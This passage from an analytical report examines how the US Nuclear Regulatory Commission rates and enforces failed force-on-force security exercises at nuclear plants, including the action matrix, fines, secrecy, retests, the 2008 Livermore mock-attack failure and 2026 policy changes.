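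The NRC's treatment of two backup power failures is harder to reconcile with an automatic Green. When the staff tried the new general process on 35 past findings, it matched the original colour in 33. In the other two, licensees had left the backup power for their security systems out of order for more than a year. One plant then lost its outside electricity, leaving its security systems without power for several hours, and the NRC rated the finding Yellow. At the other plant, an inspector found the fault before an outage occurred, and the rating was Green. The new process rates both findings White. The staff reasoned that the weakness was the same, and that the old process put too much emphasis on whether an event had happened.

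By that reasoning, the blind post should also get the same colour however it is found. Under the automatic Green, the rating depends on how the weakness is found, and it is oddly lower when attackers have shown that they can use the weakness. Suppose a controller's mistakes spoil an exercise, but inspectors notice during it that the guard cannot see the door. The exercise is indeterminate, the deficiency goes to the general process, and the licensee gets a White. If the exercise had run properly and the attackers had destroyed both pumps, the licensee would have got a Green.

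Inspectors could avoid this by treating the blind post as a separate finding. The force-on-force procedure sends a finding to the general process if it is "unrelated to exercise performance", but that description fits the blind post poorly, because the post is why the defenders lost the exercise.

Exercises can also reveal problems that the general process is likely to miss. Inspectors rate deficiencies one at a time, so they may never see how several small ones combine. A mock attack tests the whole defence at once, and the NRC calls these exercises the most realistic evaluation of a protective strategy short of an actual attack. That description is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives every defeat the lowest colour.

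A single failed exercise may be due to bad luck, so the regulator has good reason to avoid a severe rating on the day. That uncertainty does little to justify keeping the rating at Green once the licensee and the inspectors have found the cause. They can then check for the weakness directly, for example by standing at a guard post to see whether a door is visible. The regulator could have protected unlucky licensees without being lenient to the others by giving a provisional rating first, then an ordinary rating for whatever the investigation found.

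### The qualitative fallback

The general process has a fallback, Appendix M, for cases that its tables cannot handle. To use it, inspectors must consult a senior risk analyst and take the case to a planning meeting of the panel that reviews serious findings. The panel then weighs qualitative evidence along with whatever numbers exist.

The NRC expects to use Appendix M rarely, reserving it for "unique instances of significant and substantive failures" to implement a strategy that can defend against the design basis threat. A disastrous loss in an exercise could qualify, such as one in which most of the guards never reached their positions. The matrix has no Red cells and the special charts stop at Yellow, so a Red rating for physical security would apparently have to come through Appendix M.

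There is little experience of how this would work, because staff had not used Appendix M for security findings before the rewrite. They believed it applied only to safety, although it has always applied to security too. Using the appendix also brings back some of the subjectivity that the new tables were supposed to reduce. That may be acceptable for a few extreme cases, since a panel can consider facts that the tables don't cover, but it makes the result harder for a licensee to predict.

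### How a licensee can contest a rating

An inspector normally makes the first assessment. If the result looks worse than Green, NRC managers may hold a review board to agree on what the licensee did wrong and how to assess it. A Significance and Enforcement Review Panel then decides on a preliminary colour. If the colour is White or higher, the licensee can respond in writing or at a conference with the NRC before the agency issues a final decision. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

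A licensee that still disagrees can appeal to the NRC's regional administrator or the director of the responsible office, which for force-on-force findings is the office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. The NRC therefore decides appeals against its own ratings. A licensee can appeal only if it used its earlier chance to present information, so it cannot save its arguments for the appeal.

A licensee seems unable to appeal an automatic Green, because the NRC offers the conference or written response only when the preliminary colour is White or higher, and a lost exercise is never rated that high. The licensee's remaining options are to object to the scenario before the exercise or to argue afterwards that the exercise was indeterminate. In the weeks between planning and the mock attack, the NRC lets licensees challenge anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.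 Some of these disputes reach NRC management.

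## Findings, fines, orders and shutdown powers

A licensee that receives a Green rating has to do little more than fix the problem. White, Yellow and Red ratings bring extra inspections, meetings with senior NRC officials and, at the extreme, an order to shut the reactor down. The NRC can also fine licensees, but at power reactors it does so mainly for conduct that the colour ratings do not cover, such as deliberate rule-breaking. Since the NRC rated every failed exercise from 2018 to 2025 Green, its heavier powers have mattered mostly for other kinds of failure.

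### The action matrix

The NRC uses a table called the action matrix to decide how to respond to ratings. The current version is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), issued on May 14. Each column describes a level of performance, and a plant moves to the right as its performance gets worse. The inputs are inspection findings and performance indicators, figures that licensees report every quarter. Security has only one indicator, the availability of the plant's intrusion detection systems, so a plant's standing on security depends almost entirely on findings.

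| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does | What it expects of the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green results, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Routine inspections | Corrects the problems through its own programme |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more White results | Supplemental inspection | Analyses the causes and corrects them |
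| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow result | Broader supplemental inspection | Also considers whether its safety culture contributed |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The most extensive inspection, a confirmatory action letter, and possibly orders | Writes an improvement plan, pays for an outside review of its safety culture, and meets the Commission |
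| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | Shutdown order | Corrects the problems before it can restart |

A supplemental inspection is an extra visit to check that the licensee has understood what went wrong and dealt with it. A plant can't move back to the left until it passes the inspection for its current column, even if the original fault was fixed long ago.

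In rare cases the NRC can respond more or less severely than the matrix prescribes. The executive director for operations must approve the exception, and the agency publishes the decision without its sensitive details.

### One Green, one White, one Yellow

If the NRC rates the guard post's lack of a view of the north door as Green, the plant stays in column 1. The licensee corrects the problem, and the matrix requires nothing further. A lost exercise still leads to the re-visit action, which comes from the force-on-force procedure rather than the matrix.

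If the licensee also broke a rule, the NRC normally treats the breach as a non-cited violation, which means it describes the violation and the corrective action in its inspection report without issuing a formal citation. Under the NRC's *Power Reactor Inspection Reports* (2026), inspectors mark a Green violation as opened and closed in the same report if they need no reply from the licensee. A finding can also exist without a violation, for instance if the licensee failed to meet only its own standard.

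Some problems never receive even a Green finding. Inspectors can stop evaluating a very minor issue if it is unclear whether a requirement applies and settling the question would take more effort than the issue warrants. The NRC has extended this option to security issues.

A White rating moves the plant to column 2. If there is a violation, the NRC issues a notice of violation, a formal citation that can require a written reply. The NRC's *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions* classifies notices for White, Yellow and Red findings as "escalated" enforcement, along with fines and orders. The licensee must work out why the post was badly placed, and NRC inspectors return to review its analysis. An NRC branch chief or division director then discusses the case with the licensee. The agency also notifies the state governor if a security problem caused the move to column 2.

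The timing rules favour the regulator. Suppose inspectors report the blind post at the end of a visit in May and the NRC settles on a White rating in August. The finding counts from April 1, the start of the quarter in which the visit ended, and continues to count while the licensee appeals. If it concerns a deficiency from a force-on-force exercise, the NRC's security office may also have to run a new exercise before the finding can be closed.

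A Yellow finding puts the plant in column 3, where inspectors look beyond the original fault. At the north door, they would check for themselves whether other posts have the same problem and whether the licensee's safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes of its staff, helped cause it. The head of the NRC's regional office normally meets the licensee's senior managers. If the problem concerns security, the agency informs the Department of Homeland Security and Congress as well as the governor. If the plant stays in this column for three years, the licensee may have to explain why to the Commission.

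A second Yellow puts the plant in column 4 if the two overlap, and the NRC defines overlap broadly. If the licensee closes one Yellow in February and inspectors find another in March, both count from January 1, so they overlap. Once the plant is in column 4, the agency must issue a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has promised to do. The plant cannot leave column 4 until inspectors have checked those commitments, even if the licensee has closed every finding. The NRC may keep some of the extra oversight in place for up to two years afterwards.

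### The 2026 changes to White findings

Two of these rules are new. Safford recorded in January 2026 that the Commission had decided several Whites would no longer add up to column 3, and that Whites that licensees identify themselves would no longer count in the matrix. The NRC still reviews the licensee's work on self-identified Whites, but in an ordinary inspection.

The second change rewards licensees for finding their own problems. If a guard reports that he cannot see the north door and the licensee records the problem as White, the plant stays in column 1, but it moves to column 2 if an NRC inspector notices first. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner approved of the change because it gives licensees an incentive to find and resolve problems promptly.

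The first change is harder to defend for security. A plant with six White weaknesses now gets the same type of supplemental inspection as a plant with one. The licensee must analyse the six together, which helps, but they no longer move the plant to column 3. Since attackers can combine weaknesses, six Whites may be a worse sign than one Yellow. Another commissioner warned in a vote published by the NRC that the agency needed to understand the cumulative effect of its changes before making more.

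The two rules could also affect exercises once licensees run them. The NRC does not treat a "self-revealing" problem as licensee-identified, and it is unclear which description fits a flaw that lets attackers win the licensee's own exercise. The licensee organised the test and wrote the critique, but the attackers made the flaw hard to miss. If the NRC credits the licensee, even a White weakness that led to a defeat would bring no supplemental inspection. The Commission told its staff to define a licensee-identified White finding clearly, and the definition needs to settle this case.

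### Severity levels

Colours measure only how much a failure weakened the plant. If someone lied about the failure, the NRC uses an older system called traditional enforcement, which has four severity levels. According to the NRC, level I covers violations that had, or could have had, serious safety or security consequences. Level II covers significant consequences and level III moderate ones. Level IV covers violations that are more than minor but had little or no potential to cause harm.

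The agency's Enforcement Policy gives examples for each level because the difference between "serious" and "significant" is not obvious. The NRC (2026) revised several of these examples in February, including some for fuel-cycle sites.

At power reactors, traditional enforcement applies in three situations:

- The violation was wilful, which includes careless disregard as well as deliberate misconduct.
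- It interfered with the NRC's ability to oversee the plant.
- It had actual safety or security consequences.

Both systems can apply to the same events. Suppose several guards missed their weapons training and a supervisor forged the records. The missed training gets a colour because it weakens the defence, and the forgery gets a severity level because it was deliberate and misled inspectors. The severity level alone does not move the plant to a different column, but it can lead to a fine and a separate follow-up inspection.

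A lost exercise does not by itself fit any of the three situations. The guards did not lose on purpose, the NRC was watching, and the damage to the pumps was simulated. The requirement for actual consequences suits exercises especially poorly, because an exercise is meant to find a weakness before it has any. The NRC could separately pursue a wilful violation that came to light during the exercise.

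The two fuel-cycle plants that handle highly enriched uranium are outside the colour system, so every violation there gets a severity level. The definitions of those levels include consequences that could have happened, so a violation behind a lost exercise could in principle reach level III or higher without any real theft or sabotage. The eight Green-rated losses from 2018 to 2025 must all have happened at power reactors, so they do not show how the NRC would rate such a violation at a fuel-cycle plant.

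### Fines

The maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation, per day. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) kept it at the 2025 figure because the increase depends on inflation data for October 2025, which officials couldn't produce because of a government shutdown.

At the maximum daily penalty, a violation lasting 30 days would bring a fine of about $11.2 million. But the NRC does not have to charge for every day. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Clarifying Civil Penalty Process* (2011) reported that the agency sets a base penalty for the first day, then decides case by case whether to add a daily amount for some or all of the others. That amount may be below the legal limit.

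Actual fines are much smaller than the maximum. In 2025 the NRC proposed $203,400 in penalties across all types of licensee, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). That was less than the maximum for one violation on one day. The penalties came from 12 cases, two involving wilfulness, and averaged about $17,000 a case. The five-year average was higher, at $311,400 a year, partly because of large penalties for operating reactors in 2021.

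The NRC considers a high proportion of notices without fines a good result, because it suggests that most licensees find and correct violations themselves. That may be right, but an agency reluctant to fine anyone would produce the same figures.

Under the policy, the NRC does not normally impose civil penalties for findings with a colour, although it considers a penalty for any violation with actual consequences. The main consequences of a White or Yellow security finding for the licensee are therefore staff time, repairs and unwelcome attention from the regulator.

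### Orders and shutdowns

An order can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Unlike a fine, it does not require a violation. The NRC can issue one because of a threat to public health and safety or to the common defence and security.

When attackers win by an unforeseen route, the exercise may produce no finding. According to its Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025), the NRC can still require measures beyond its existing regulations when new information reveals an unforeseen security issue. For example, it could order the licensee to build a new guard position without accusing it of wrongdoing.

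Under the policy, the NRC can demand immediate action, including a shutdown, on two grounds. One is a violation so significant that the plant no longer has adequate protection. The other is a breakdown in the licensee's controls bad enough to cast doubt on its ability to provide that protection. The NRC can also let a plant keep operating in violation of a rule if the risk is small. The agency revised the policy in February 2026, but none of the changes it listed concerned these powers.

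Column 5 of the matrix also leads to a shutdown order. The NRC's examples of what would justify one include several escalated violations and a pattern of managers failing to stop significant problems from recurring. A plant would normally pass through column 4 first, but does not have to. Once a plant is shut down over its performance, the NRC can move it to a separate oversight process, with a restart checklist and special inspections, and keep it there until the agency authorises a restart.

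A shutdown would usually hurt a licensee far more than a fine. A plant that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its electricity at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day, more than two and a half times the maximum daily penalty for a violation. A loss that large makes the threat of a shutdown powerful, but it also makes regulators and courts likely to demand strong evidence before ordering or upholding one.

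The NRC can use these powers even after a Green finding, because the matrix does not limit the agency's authority under the Atomic Energy Act. If an exercise showed that a plant was essentially undefended and extra guards could not fix the problem, the NRC could order a shutdown whatever the finding's colour. But it would have to make that decision outside its normal scale, without a rating to support it.

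### What the NRC did in 2025

The NRC's security results for 2025 contain no finding above Green.

| | Power reactors | Fuel-cycle sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 156 | 6 | 162 |
| Green findings | 57 | Not used | 57 |
| White, Yellow or Red findings | 0 | Not used | 0 |
| Severity level IV violations | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Violations above severity level IV | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All findings | 61 | 3 | 64 |

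Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 findings at power reactors. Force-on-force inspections produced five.

The total of 64 findings was 48% lower than in 2024, while the number of inspections fell by only 10%, from 180 to 162. Some of the improvement may be real. The NRC attributes much of the drop to fewer findings in cybersecurity, access control and equipment maintenance. But it also cites its own move towards "more risk-informed, performance-based inspection activities", and in June 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples its procedures require. Inspectors who check fewer things will usually find fewer faults, so the figures are weak evidence that security improved by nearly half.

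Overall plant ratings were similarly good. Davies (2026) reported in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that 90 reactors were in the top category for 2025, five were in the second, and none were in the lower three. The five had one or two issues of low significance to resolve. Those issues probably concerned safety rather than security, because the NRC issued no security finding above Green that year.

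The two violations above severity level IV are the only sign of tougher enforcement in the security results. The NRC keeps the details in a non-public enclosure, so outsiders cannot tell what the licensees did, whether an exercise was involved, or whether either paid a fine. The public totals show that for eight years the NRC put each loss in the category that normally brings neither a fine nor an order, but they don't rule out that an exercise has at some point led to a penalty.

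### What the public learns

The Commission withholds the details of security findings so that potential attackers cannot use them. If it published the details of the blind post, readers would learn which door to use, and the licensee might need weeks to fix the problem.

Under the NRC's rules, a public assessment letter may mention that a plant has "one or more greater-than-Green security inputs", but it may not give their number or colours. A plant that reaches column 3 or 4 solely because of security inputs does not need a formal public meeting, whereas one that gets there because of a faulty pump does.

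The matrix can still reveal the hidden colour of a security finding. The NRC publishes each plant's column, and since the 2026 changes a single Yellow is the only thing that puts a plant in column 3. If a plant is in column 3 and has no safety result above Green, anyone who knows the rules can work out that it has a Yellow security finding, though not what the weakness is.

The secrecy is more effective for Green findings. The public can see that a security finding was of very low significance, but not whether it came from a lost exercise or a small lapse in cybersecurity. The annual report gives the number of exercises that guards lost nationwide without naming the plants, so someone living near a reactor can learn that two defences failed in 2025 but not whether the local one did.

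Secrecy removes a form of pressure that might otherwise make up for small fines. Companies often care about a failed inspection because customers, investors and local newspapers hear of it. A licensee that loses an exercise faces questions mainly from the NRC and the members of Congress who receive the classified results. Governors hear about security problems only when a plant moves to column 2 or beyond, which a Green finding never causes.

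Secrecy is most justified while the weakness is unrepaired. Once the licensee has fixed it and passed a new exercise, the NRC could name the plant and the year it failed without describing the mock attackers' route. Some risk would remain, since a real attacker might take a past defeat as a sign of a weak guard force. But the guards would have just shown that they could win, and the licensee would have a reason to avoid being named again.

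## Corrective action and retesting

After a failed exercise, the licensee must fix the weakness through its corrective action programme, and the NRC must then check whether the fix works. The rules for that check took effect in January 2026, but the Commission has since approved dropping parts of the procedure.

### From log entry to permanent change

Inspectors judge corrective action programmes using the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), which covers every kind of fault at a plant, from leaking pipes to badly placed guards. Suppose again that the attackers destroyed pumps A and B because the guard assigned to the north door could not see it.

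The licensee first enters the problem in its log. The NRC expects plant staff to log even small problems, with enough detail for others to act on them. For example, "The assigned post has no view of the north door" is more useful than "Guards failed to stop the attackers" because it gives the security planners something to check. The licensee then ranks the problem by its safety or security significance, which determines how much staff time and management attention it gets.

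The cause analysis has to establish why the post was in the wrong place and how far the problem extends, because moving one guard would not correct related problems elsewhere. For example, a planner may have chosen the position from a site map that predates the storage tank now blocking the view. Other posts chosen from the same map may also have blocked views, which would be part of what the NRC calls the extent of condition. The old map may also have led the licensee to misjudge how long attackers would need to cross the yard, which would be part of the extent of cause.

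The licensee then makes a permanent change. For example, it could build a raised position that overlooks the door, rewrite the protective strategy around it and train the guards to use it. Construction goes into the plant's work schedule, where it competes with maintenance. If the licensee postpones or cancels the job, the NRC expects it to evaluate the consequences and find another way to cover the weakness in the meantime.

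Finally, the licensee has to confirm that the finished work corrected the original problem. For the most serious class of problem, a "significant condition adverse to quality", the NRC also expects the licensee to track the actions meant to prevent a recurrence until they are complete, and to review later whether they worked. Its criteria do not include that later review for less serious problems. The NRC does not specify which class a lost exercise belongs to, and a licensee with a Green finding could argue for the less serious one.

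The NRC's routine checks on corrective action are limited. Every three years a team, usually of two inspectors, spends 64 to 81 hours at a site assessing the whole corrective action programme. Inspectors also examine seven to nine selected problems a year in depth. The NRC reminds team leaders to cover security, but they must also cover reactor safety, radiation protection and emergency planning in the same hours. Inspectors follow up unfinished corrections for every White, Yellow or Red finding, but only a sample of those for Green findings. Without a special rule for failed exercises, the NRC might never check a correction such as a new guard post at the north door.

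### The re-visit rules

The re-visit action is a special rule that depends on the outcome of the exercise and, if the outcome was indeterminate, on how much the inspectors still learned.

| Outcome | What the inspectors have to go on | Re-visit action |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | The attackers took the complete target set | Review of the corrections and a new exercise conducted by the NRC |
| Indeterminate | No usable observations | New exercise conducted by the NRC |
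| Indeterminate | Usable observations, but several problems in the guards' performance or significant controller errors | The NRC observes an exercise conducted by the licensee |
| Indeterminate | Usable observations, with problems limited to individual guards or less serious controller errors | Review of the corrections |

The last three rows are the NRC's examples rather than fixed rules. The agency requires a new NRC exercise when the first produced no usable data. Otherwise, the inspection team chooses, with advice from NRC managers.

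A licensee's exercise observed by the NRC is weaker evidence than an exercise the NRC runs itself. The NRC lists three features of its own exercises that reduce conflicts of interest: an independent mock adversary force, standardised laser gear, and scenarios that the agency develops itself. None of these applied when it observed a licensee's exercise. NRC exercises have never been fully independent of the industry, because industry bodies manage the adversary teams, and licensees have had more say in the scenarios since July 2026. But a licensee that chooses the attack, the attackers and the equipment has more opportunity to make the retest easy, even unintentionally.

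The public procedure sets no deadline for the retest. The NRC's detailed inspection procedure for the exercises may set one, but it is not public. The law requires a security evaluation at least every three years, so a plant would eventually be due for another exercise anyway, but three years is a very loose limit for a plant that has just failed one.

A short deadline could also cause problems. If the NRC returned after a month, the licensee might still have an extra guard at the north door and no permanent post. The guards could win because of the extra guard, and the inspectors would learn little about the defence that will remain after he leaves. But a long wait leaves the plant relying on a temporary arrangement that nobody has tested in a full exercise. One solution would be to set two dates, an early one for checking the temporary protection and a later one for testing the permanent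 change.

### What a successful retest shows

Suppose a site would lose 30% of attacks like the one in its retest. Few people would call that an adequate defence for a reactor, but the site still passes a single exercise 70% of the time. More exercises separate good sites from bad ones, though slowly. If each exercise is independent of the others, these are the chances of winning every one:

| Exercises in a row | Site that loses 3% of attacks | Site that loses 30% of attacks |
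|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 70% |
| 2 | 94% | 49% |
| 3 | 91% | 34% |
| 5 | 86% | 17% |
| 9 | 76% | 4% |

The weaker site's chance of passing falls below 5% only if passing requires at least nine straight wins. At one NRC exercise every three years, nine exercises would take more than two decades, and about a quarter of the better sites would lose at least one of them.

The earlier invented example, in which 40 weak plants and 27 sound ones lost an exercise, gives a similar result. If all 67 took a retest without repairing anything, about 24 weak plants and 26 sound ones would pass. Nearly half the plants counted as recovered would still be weak.

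The NRC is right to require a review of the corrections as well as a new exercise, because licensees do make repairs. If a licensee adds a guard post, for example, reviewers can check the view from it directly, and the exercise then tests whether the whole defence works with that post in it.

The value of a retest depends on the attackers' route. If they return to the north door and the guards win, that is good evidence that the repair works, although the guards will be expecting them there. An attack from the south tests the rest of the site but may not test the repair at all. The public rules require neither route. If there is only one retest, a new route that still passes within view of the repaired post is probably better.

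### When the retest fails too

A second loss is much stronger evidence of weakness than the first, because bad luck can plausibly explain one defeat but rarely two in a row. Of the 67 plants in the example, about 17 would lose again, and 16 of those would be weak.

The finding is Green again, but the NRC's procedure lets inspectors ask whether the licensee's corrections failed, helped cause the second loss, or had nothing to do with it.

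At the north door, inspectors could find any of these:

- The attackers came through the north door again because a parked lorry blocked the view from the new post. The repair did not work.
- The attackers came through the south fence, where a sensor had a fault that nobody knew about. This is a new weakness.
- The attackers came through the south fence because the licensee had moved the southern guard to the north door. The repair created the weakness.

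Inspectors can distinguish a repeated weakness from a new one by comparing the route, the guards' movements and the cause of the second defeat with the licensee's record of the first. The distinction is not always clear in practice. The southern sensor's failure may be a new weakness, for example, but result from the same poor maintenance that the first cause analysis should have uncovered.

When a site fails a retest, the remedy depends on whether an earlier repair did not work or the exercise exposed a new weakness. If a repair did not work, the licensee may have misunderstood the cause, and inspectors have reason to doubt its other repairs too. A new weakness gives inspectors less reason to doubt the repair and more reason to doubt the site's defence in general.

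The procedure is less clear about what follows a second failure than what follows a first. One part requires a new NRC exercise after any ineffective outcome, but another, written for retests, lists a further NRC exercise, an observed licensee exercise and a review of corrections as options that inspectors may consider. The stricter reading seems more sensible, since a plant that has failed twice needs at least as much checking as one that has failed once. The procedure does not limit the number of retests or specify when repeated failure leads to an order or a shutdown, so the NRC would have to use its general powers to impose either.

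### The 2008 failure at Livermore

The public record doesn't connect particular NRC retests to named plants, so the most detailed account of a failure and its repair comes from a government site, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons and is not an NRC licensee. A private contractor runs it under the oversight of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. In 2008 the laboratory kept weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a complex called the Superblock, so its guards had to prevent theft as well as sabotage.

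That April the department's Office of Independent Oversight, which inspects security separately from the NNSA, staged a mock attack there. The attackers used all-terrain vehicles and cutting torches, officials told The Washington Times (2008). They defeated the guards and reached the simulated nuclear material, according to *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle* (2008), by the watchdog group POGO.

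The fullest account is *Nuclear Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It describes a guard force whose members did well in individual tests but could not fight as a team. They communicated poorly, their commanders could not direct them effectively, and some guards did not go to the fighting positions in the response plan.

The laboratory's most powerful weapon, an armoured vehicle with a multi-barrelled machine gun, also failed. The security plan treated it as key to the defence, but it had numerous technical problems. The guards could not test it at the Superblock because of safety and security concerns, or train with it at a nearby range because of environmental concerns. Earlier tests had measured how quickly guards reached the weapon and positioned it, but not how well it would work in an attack.

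Controllers made mistakes as well, failing to pass on information about simulated explosions that might have affected the result. Under the NRC's rules, a licensee might have used such errors to argue that the exercise was indeterminate. The department's inspectors still gave the guard force their lowest rating, which was reasonable given how many other weaknesses they found, including in separate tests of the guards' skills.

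The laboratory should have caught much of this through its own checks. It had skipped its compulsory annual exercise in 2007, so its guards had not fought a full mock attack for 16 months. Its quarterly reports listed all the required tests on key parts of the defence as complete, without giving the results. About six months before the inspection, the NNSA's local office had rated the laboratory's security performance 100% satisfactory, relying partly on the contractor's records instead of testing the guards itself.

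### The repairs and the retests

NNSA sent help quickly. It announced in *Security Inspection of Livermore Lab Completed* (2008), issued on May 9, that a team of security experts had already gone to assess the laboratory's response. The formal process was much slower. The laboratory wrote a corrective action plan for each of 54 deficiencies, some in cybersecurity. It submitted interim plans in mid-July, a week after the final inspection report, but the inspectors did not agree to the last of the physical security plans until December 15, almost eight months after the inspection. The laboratory sensibly started work without waiting for approval, since even an unapproved improvement was better than leaving a weakness in place.

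The plans contained 257 steps. By December 2008 the laboratory reported completing 136 (74%) of the 185 steps that dealt with its four weakest areas. This figure measures only how many steps were completed, and GAO noted that the department intended to focus its next inspection on whether the corrections were effective.

The people involved did not fully agree on what caused the defeat. The laboratory concluded that the main cause was how it had allocated its resources, and its officials thought the security budget could not cover everything. The inspectors thought the laboratory had enough money and staff. Security officials at NNSA headquarters mainly blamed a lack of training. These explanations call for different fixes. More money helps little if managers spend it on the wrong things, and more exercises are hard to sustain without money. The laboratory ran more exercises, guards' overtime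 rose by 30%, and the NNSA covered a $5.5 million shortfall.

Although the guards had just shown that they could not reliably protect weapons-grade material, the laboratory's analysts rated 43% of the deficiencies as negligible risks and the rest as low, partly because they considered the worst case unlikely. A regulator that let the operator's own risk ratings set the pace of repairs would have had little reason to hurry.

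The failure cost the contractor money. It earned about $1.3 million of the $14.3 million incentive fee available for operations that year, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2008 Performance Evaluation Report* (2008). Safety and environmental problems also contributed to the low award, but the roughly $13 million the contractor missed was more than 60 times the total penalties the NRC proposed for all its licensees in 2025. As the contractor's customer, the NNSA could withhold the fee without proving a violation. It blamed the laboratory's leaders for failing to learn of the conditions and correct them before the inspection.

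The guards won four full-scale exercises in 2008, two in August and two in November. The laboratory ran these itself while NNSA officials watched. The department's inspectors planned to return in April 2009 to run their own. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *2009 LLNL Annual Report* (2009) reports that the 2009 review confirmed the improvement and that the guards "quickly repelled" attackers drawn from across the department's sites in the yearly exercise. In the laboratory's *Lab receives excellent marks for FY09* (2009), the director reported that positive inspection results had helped raise the laboratory's operations rating from satisfactory to good.

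This is encouraging, but most of the information comes from the organisation under inspection. In *Livermore Lab Says New Review Shows Improved Security*, Lobsenz described the contractor's announcement as a striking departure from the department's usual secrecy about such reviews. The five straight wins are also limited evidence, because a site that lost 30% of attacks would still win five in a row about one time in six, and the laboratory had organised four of these exercises itself.

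### Repairs that did not last

Livermore had corrected several of the same problems before, and GAO set out how they returned.

| Problem | Earlier failure | Apparent repair | April 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the site's vulnerabilities | Deficient in 1999 | A model for other weapons sites in 2000 | Deficient again |
| Guards' training and command | Weak in 2002 | Guards performed well in the 2006 exercise | Significantly weak again |
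| Protection of classified material | Lowest rating in 1999 | Satisfactory six months later | Lowest rating again |

The earlier follow-up checks may well have been accurate. The guards could probably defend the site in 2006, but they then stopped practising, and by 2008 they could not. A retest shows the state of a defence only on the day of the test, so it cannot detect a later decline. Skills such as directing a team under fire fade unless people keep using them, whereas a raised guard post is still there years later. Repairs that depend on training therefore need repeated tests more than physical repairs do.

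GAO recommended paying the contractor to keep up the improvements. The NNSA put such incentives in its evaluation plans for 2010, 2011 and 2012, and the contractor could also earn a contract extension, as GAO later confirmed. The NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2010 Performance Evaluation Report* (2010) rated security "very good" and noted significant improvements to the testing programme that had missed the machine gun's faults. Nobody can know whether these repairs would have lasted as long as the earlier ones had needed to, because the most dangerous material was gone by late 2012.

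### Removing the target

The government was already removing the plutonium and uranium before the lost exercise, so the loss did not force the removal. In October 2006 Congress set a goal of removing this material from the national security laboratories by March 2012, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012). The first shipment left Livermore late in 2006, when NNSA planned to finish by 2014 (NNSA 2006). The agency had moved its target from 2014 up to 2012 by the time it published *Consolidation of Nuclear Weapons Material Continues* (2008) in January 2008, three months before the exercise. By late March, about a quarter of the material was gone (NNSA 2008).

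The main reasons were cost and location. Plaue (2012) wrote in *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012*, a report for the federal board that oversees safety at such sites, that the project was mainly meant to cut Livermore's security costs. Defense Daily also reported concern that attackers could use the surrounding residential neighbourhoods to get close to the fence undetected.

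If anything, the removal plan contributed to the failure. Because the material was leaving, the department cancelled planned security upgrades and let Livermore prepare for an older, less demanding version of the design basis threat. The guards lost to that weaker threat in the exercise. Laboratory officials also told GAO that highly experienced employees had left after the department announced that the site would lose its high-security role, and that the announcement had hurt morale. The department's decisions were defensible, since expensive upgrades make little sense for a site with four years left in that role, but they increased the risk during those years.

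The failure made faster removal look attractive, and the laboratory examined three ways to achieve it. It could add workers or equipment, ship the material elsewhere for processing, or relax the packaging rules. GAO agreed that none of these would speed up removal substantially. Each package of plutonium oxide took about two months to prepare, and the laboratory had more than 250 packages of material to ship. The existing equipment already ran day and night, and new equipment would take years to start up. Other sites lacked storage space for unpackaged material, and looser rules would have created unacceptable risks.

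Removing the material therefore could not replace guards in the short term. The laboratory had to keep a capable force at a site that would soon no longer need it, so it offered each eligible guard $50,000 over three years to stay. It expected these bonuses to cost about $15.2 million. The last of the material left the site in September 2012, more than four years after the lost exercise.

The laboratory estimated that removing the material would cost $41.3 million, before inflation and contingencies, and the NNSA expected to save about $30 million a year in security. Even with the guards' bonuses included, the savings would cover the cost in about two years. Removal also meant that a later decline in the guards' performance could not put the material at risk at the laboratory. Some of the danger remained, because much of the material went to other sites that then had to protect it.

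Removal is not necessarily permanent, either. In January, Strzemp (2026) reported on a proposal to raise the security category of Livermore's plutonium facility so that the laboratory could again hold Category II quantities of material, which it had spent six years removing. The NNSA had recently withdrawn its plan to publish a draft environmental report on the proposal for public comment.

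## Whether a failed exercise should carry a penalty

Until mid-2026, a licensee whose guards lost an exercise received a Green finding and had to take a retest. The Commission has now approved ending the finding, and the retest requirement may have ended too. Supporters think licensees will learn more from exercises they cannot fail. The main public criticism concerns another part of the same decision, which will eventually let licensees run the exercises themselves.

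### What the staff proposed and what the Commission ordered

King sent the commissioners the staff's proposal, SECY-26-0015, on February 3. A lost exercise would no longer count by itself as a performance deficiency or a finding, and inspectors would stop using the words "effective" and "ineffective". Licensees could write the attack scenarios, subject to NRC approval. The staff also wanted to restore the second exercise that the NRC had dropped from each inspection a month earlier.

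On April 2 the Commission approved these changes except for the second exercise. Although the staff had not proposed it, the Commission also ordered the NRC to stop running exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and instead observe one that the licensee conducts, Safford recorded. The staff must present a plan for this change by June 2028.

The idea of ending NRC-led exercises came from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. By the NRC's account, NEI asked in March 2025 only that licensees write the scenarios. In July it asked the agency to end NRC-led exercises at operating plants. It repeated that request in September, but said that if the agency refused, it could accept licensee-written scenarios approved by the NRC.

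| Question | NEI | NRC staff | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a loss bring a finding? | No | No | No |
| Who should run the exercises? | Licensees | The NRC, two per inspection | The NRC, one per inspection, then licensees after 2028 |
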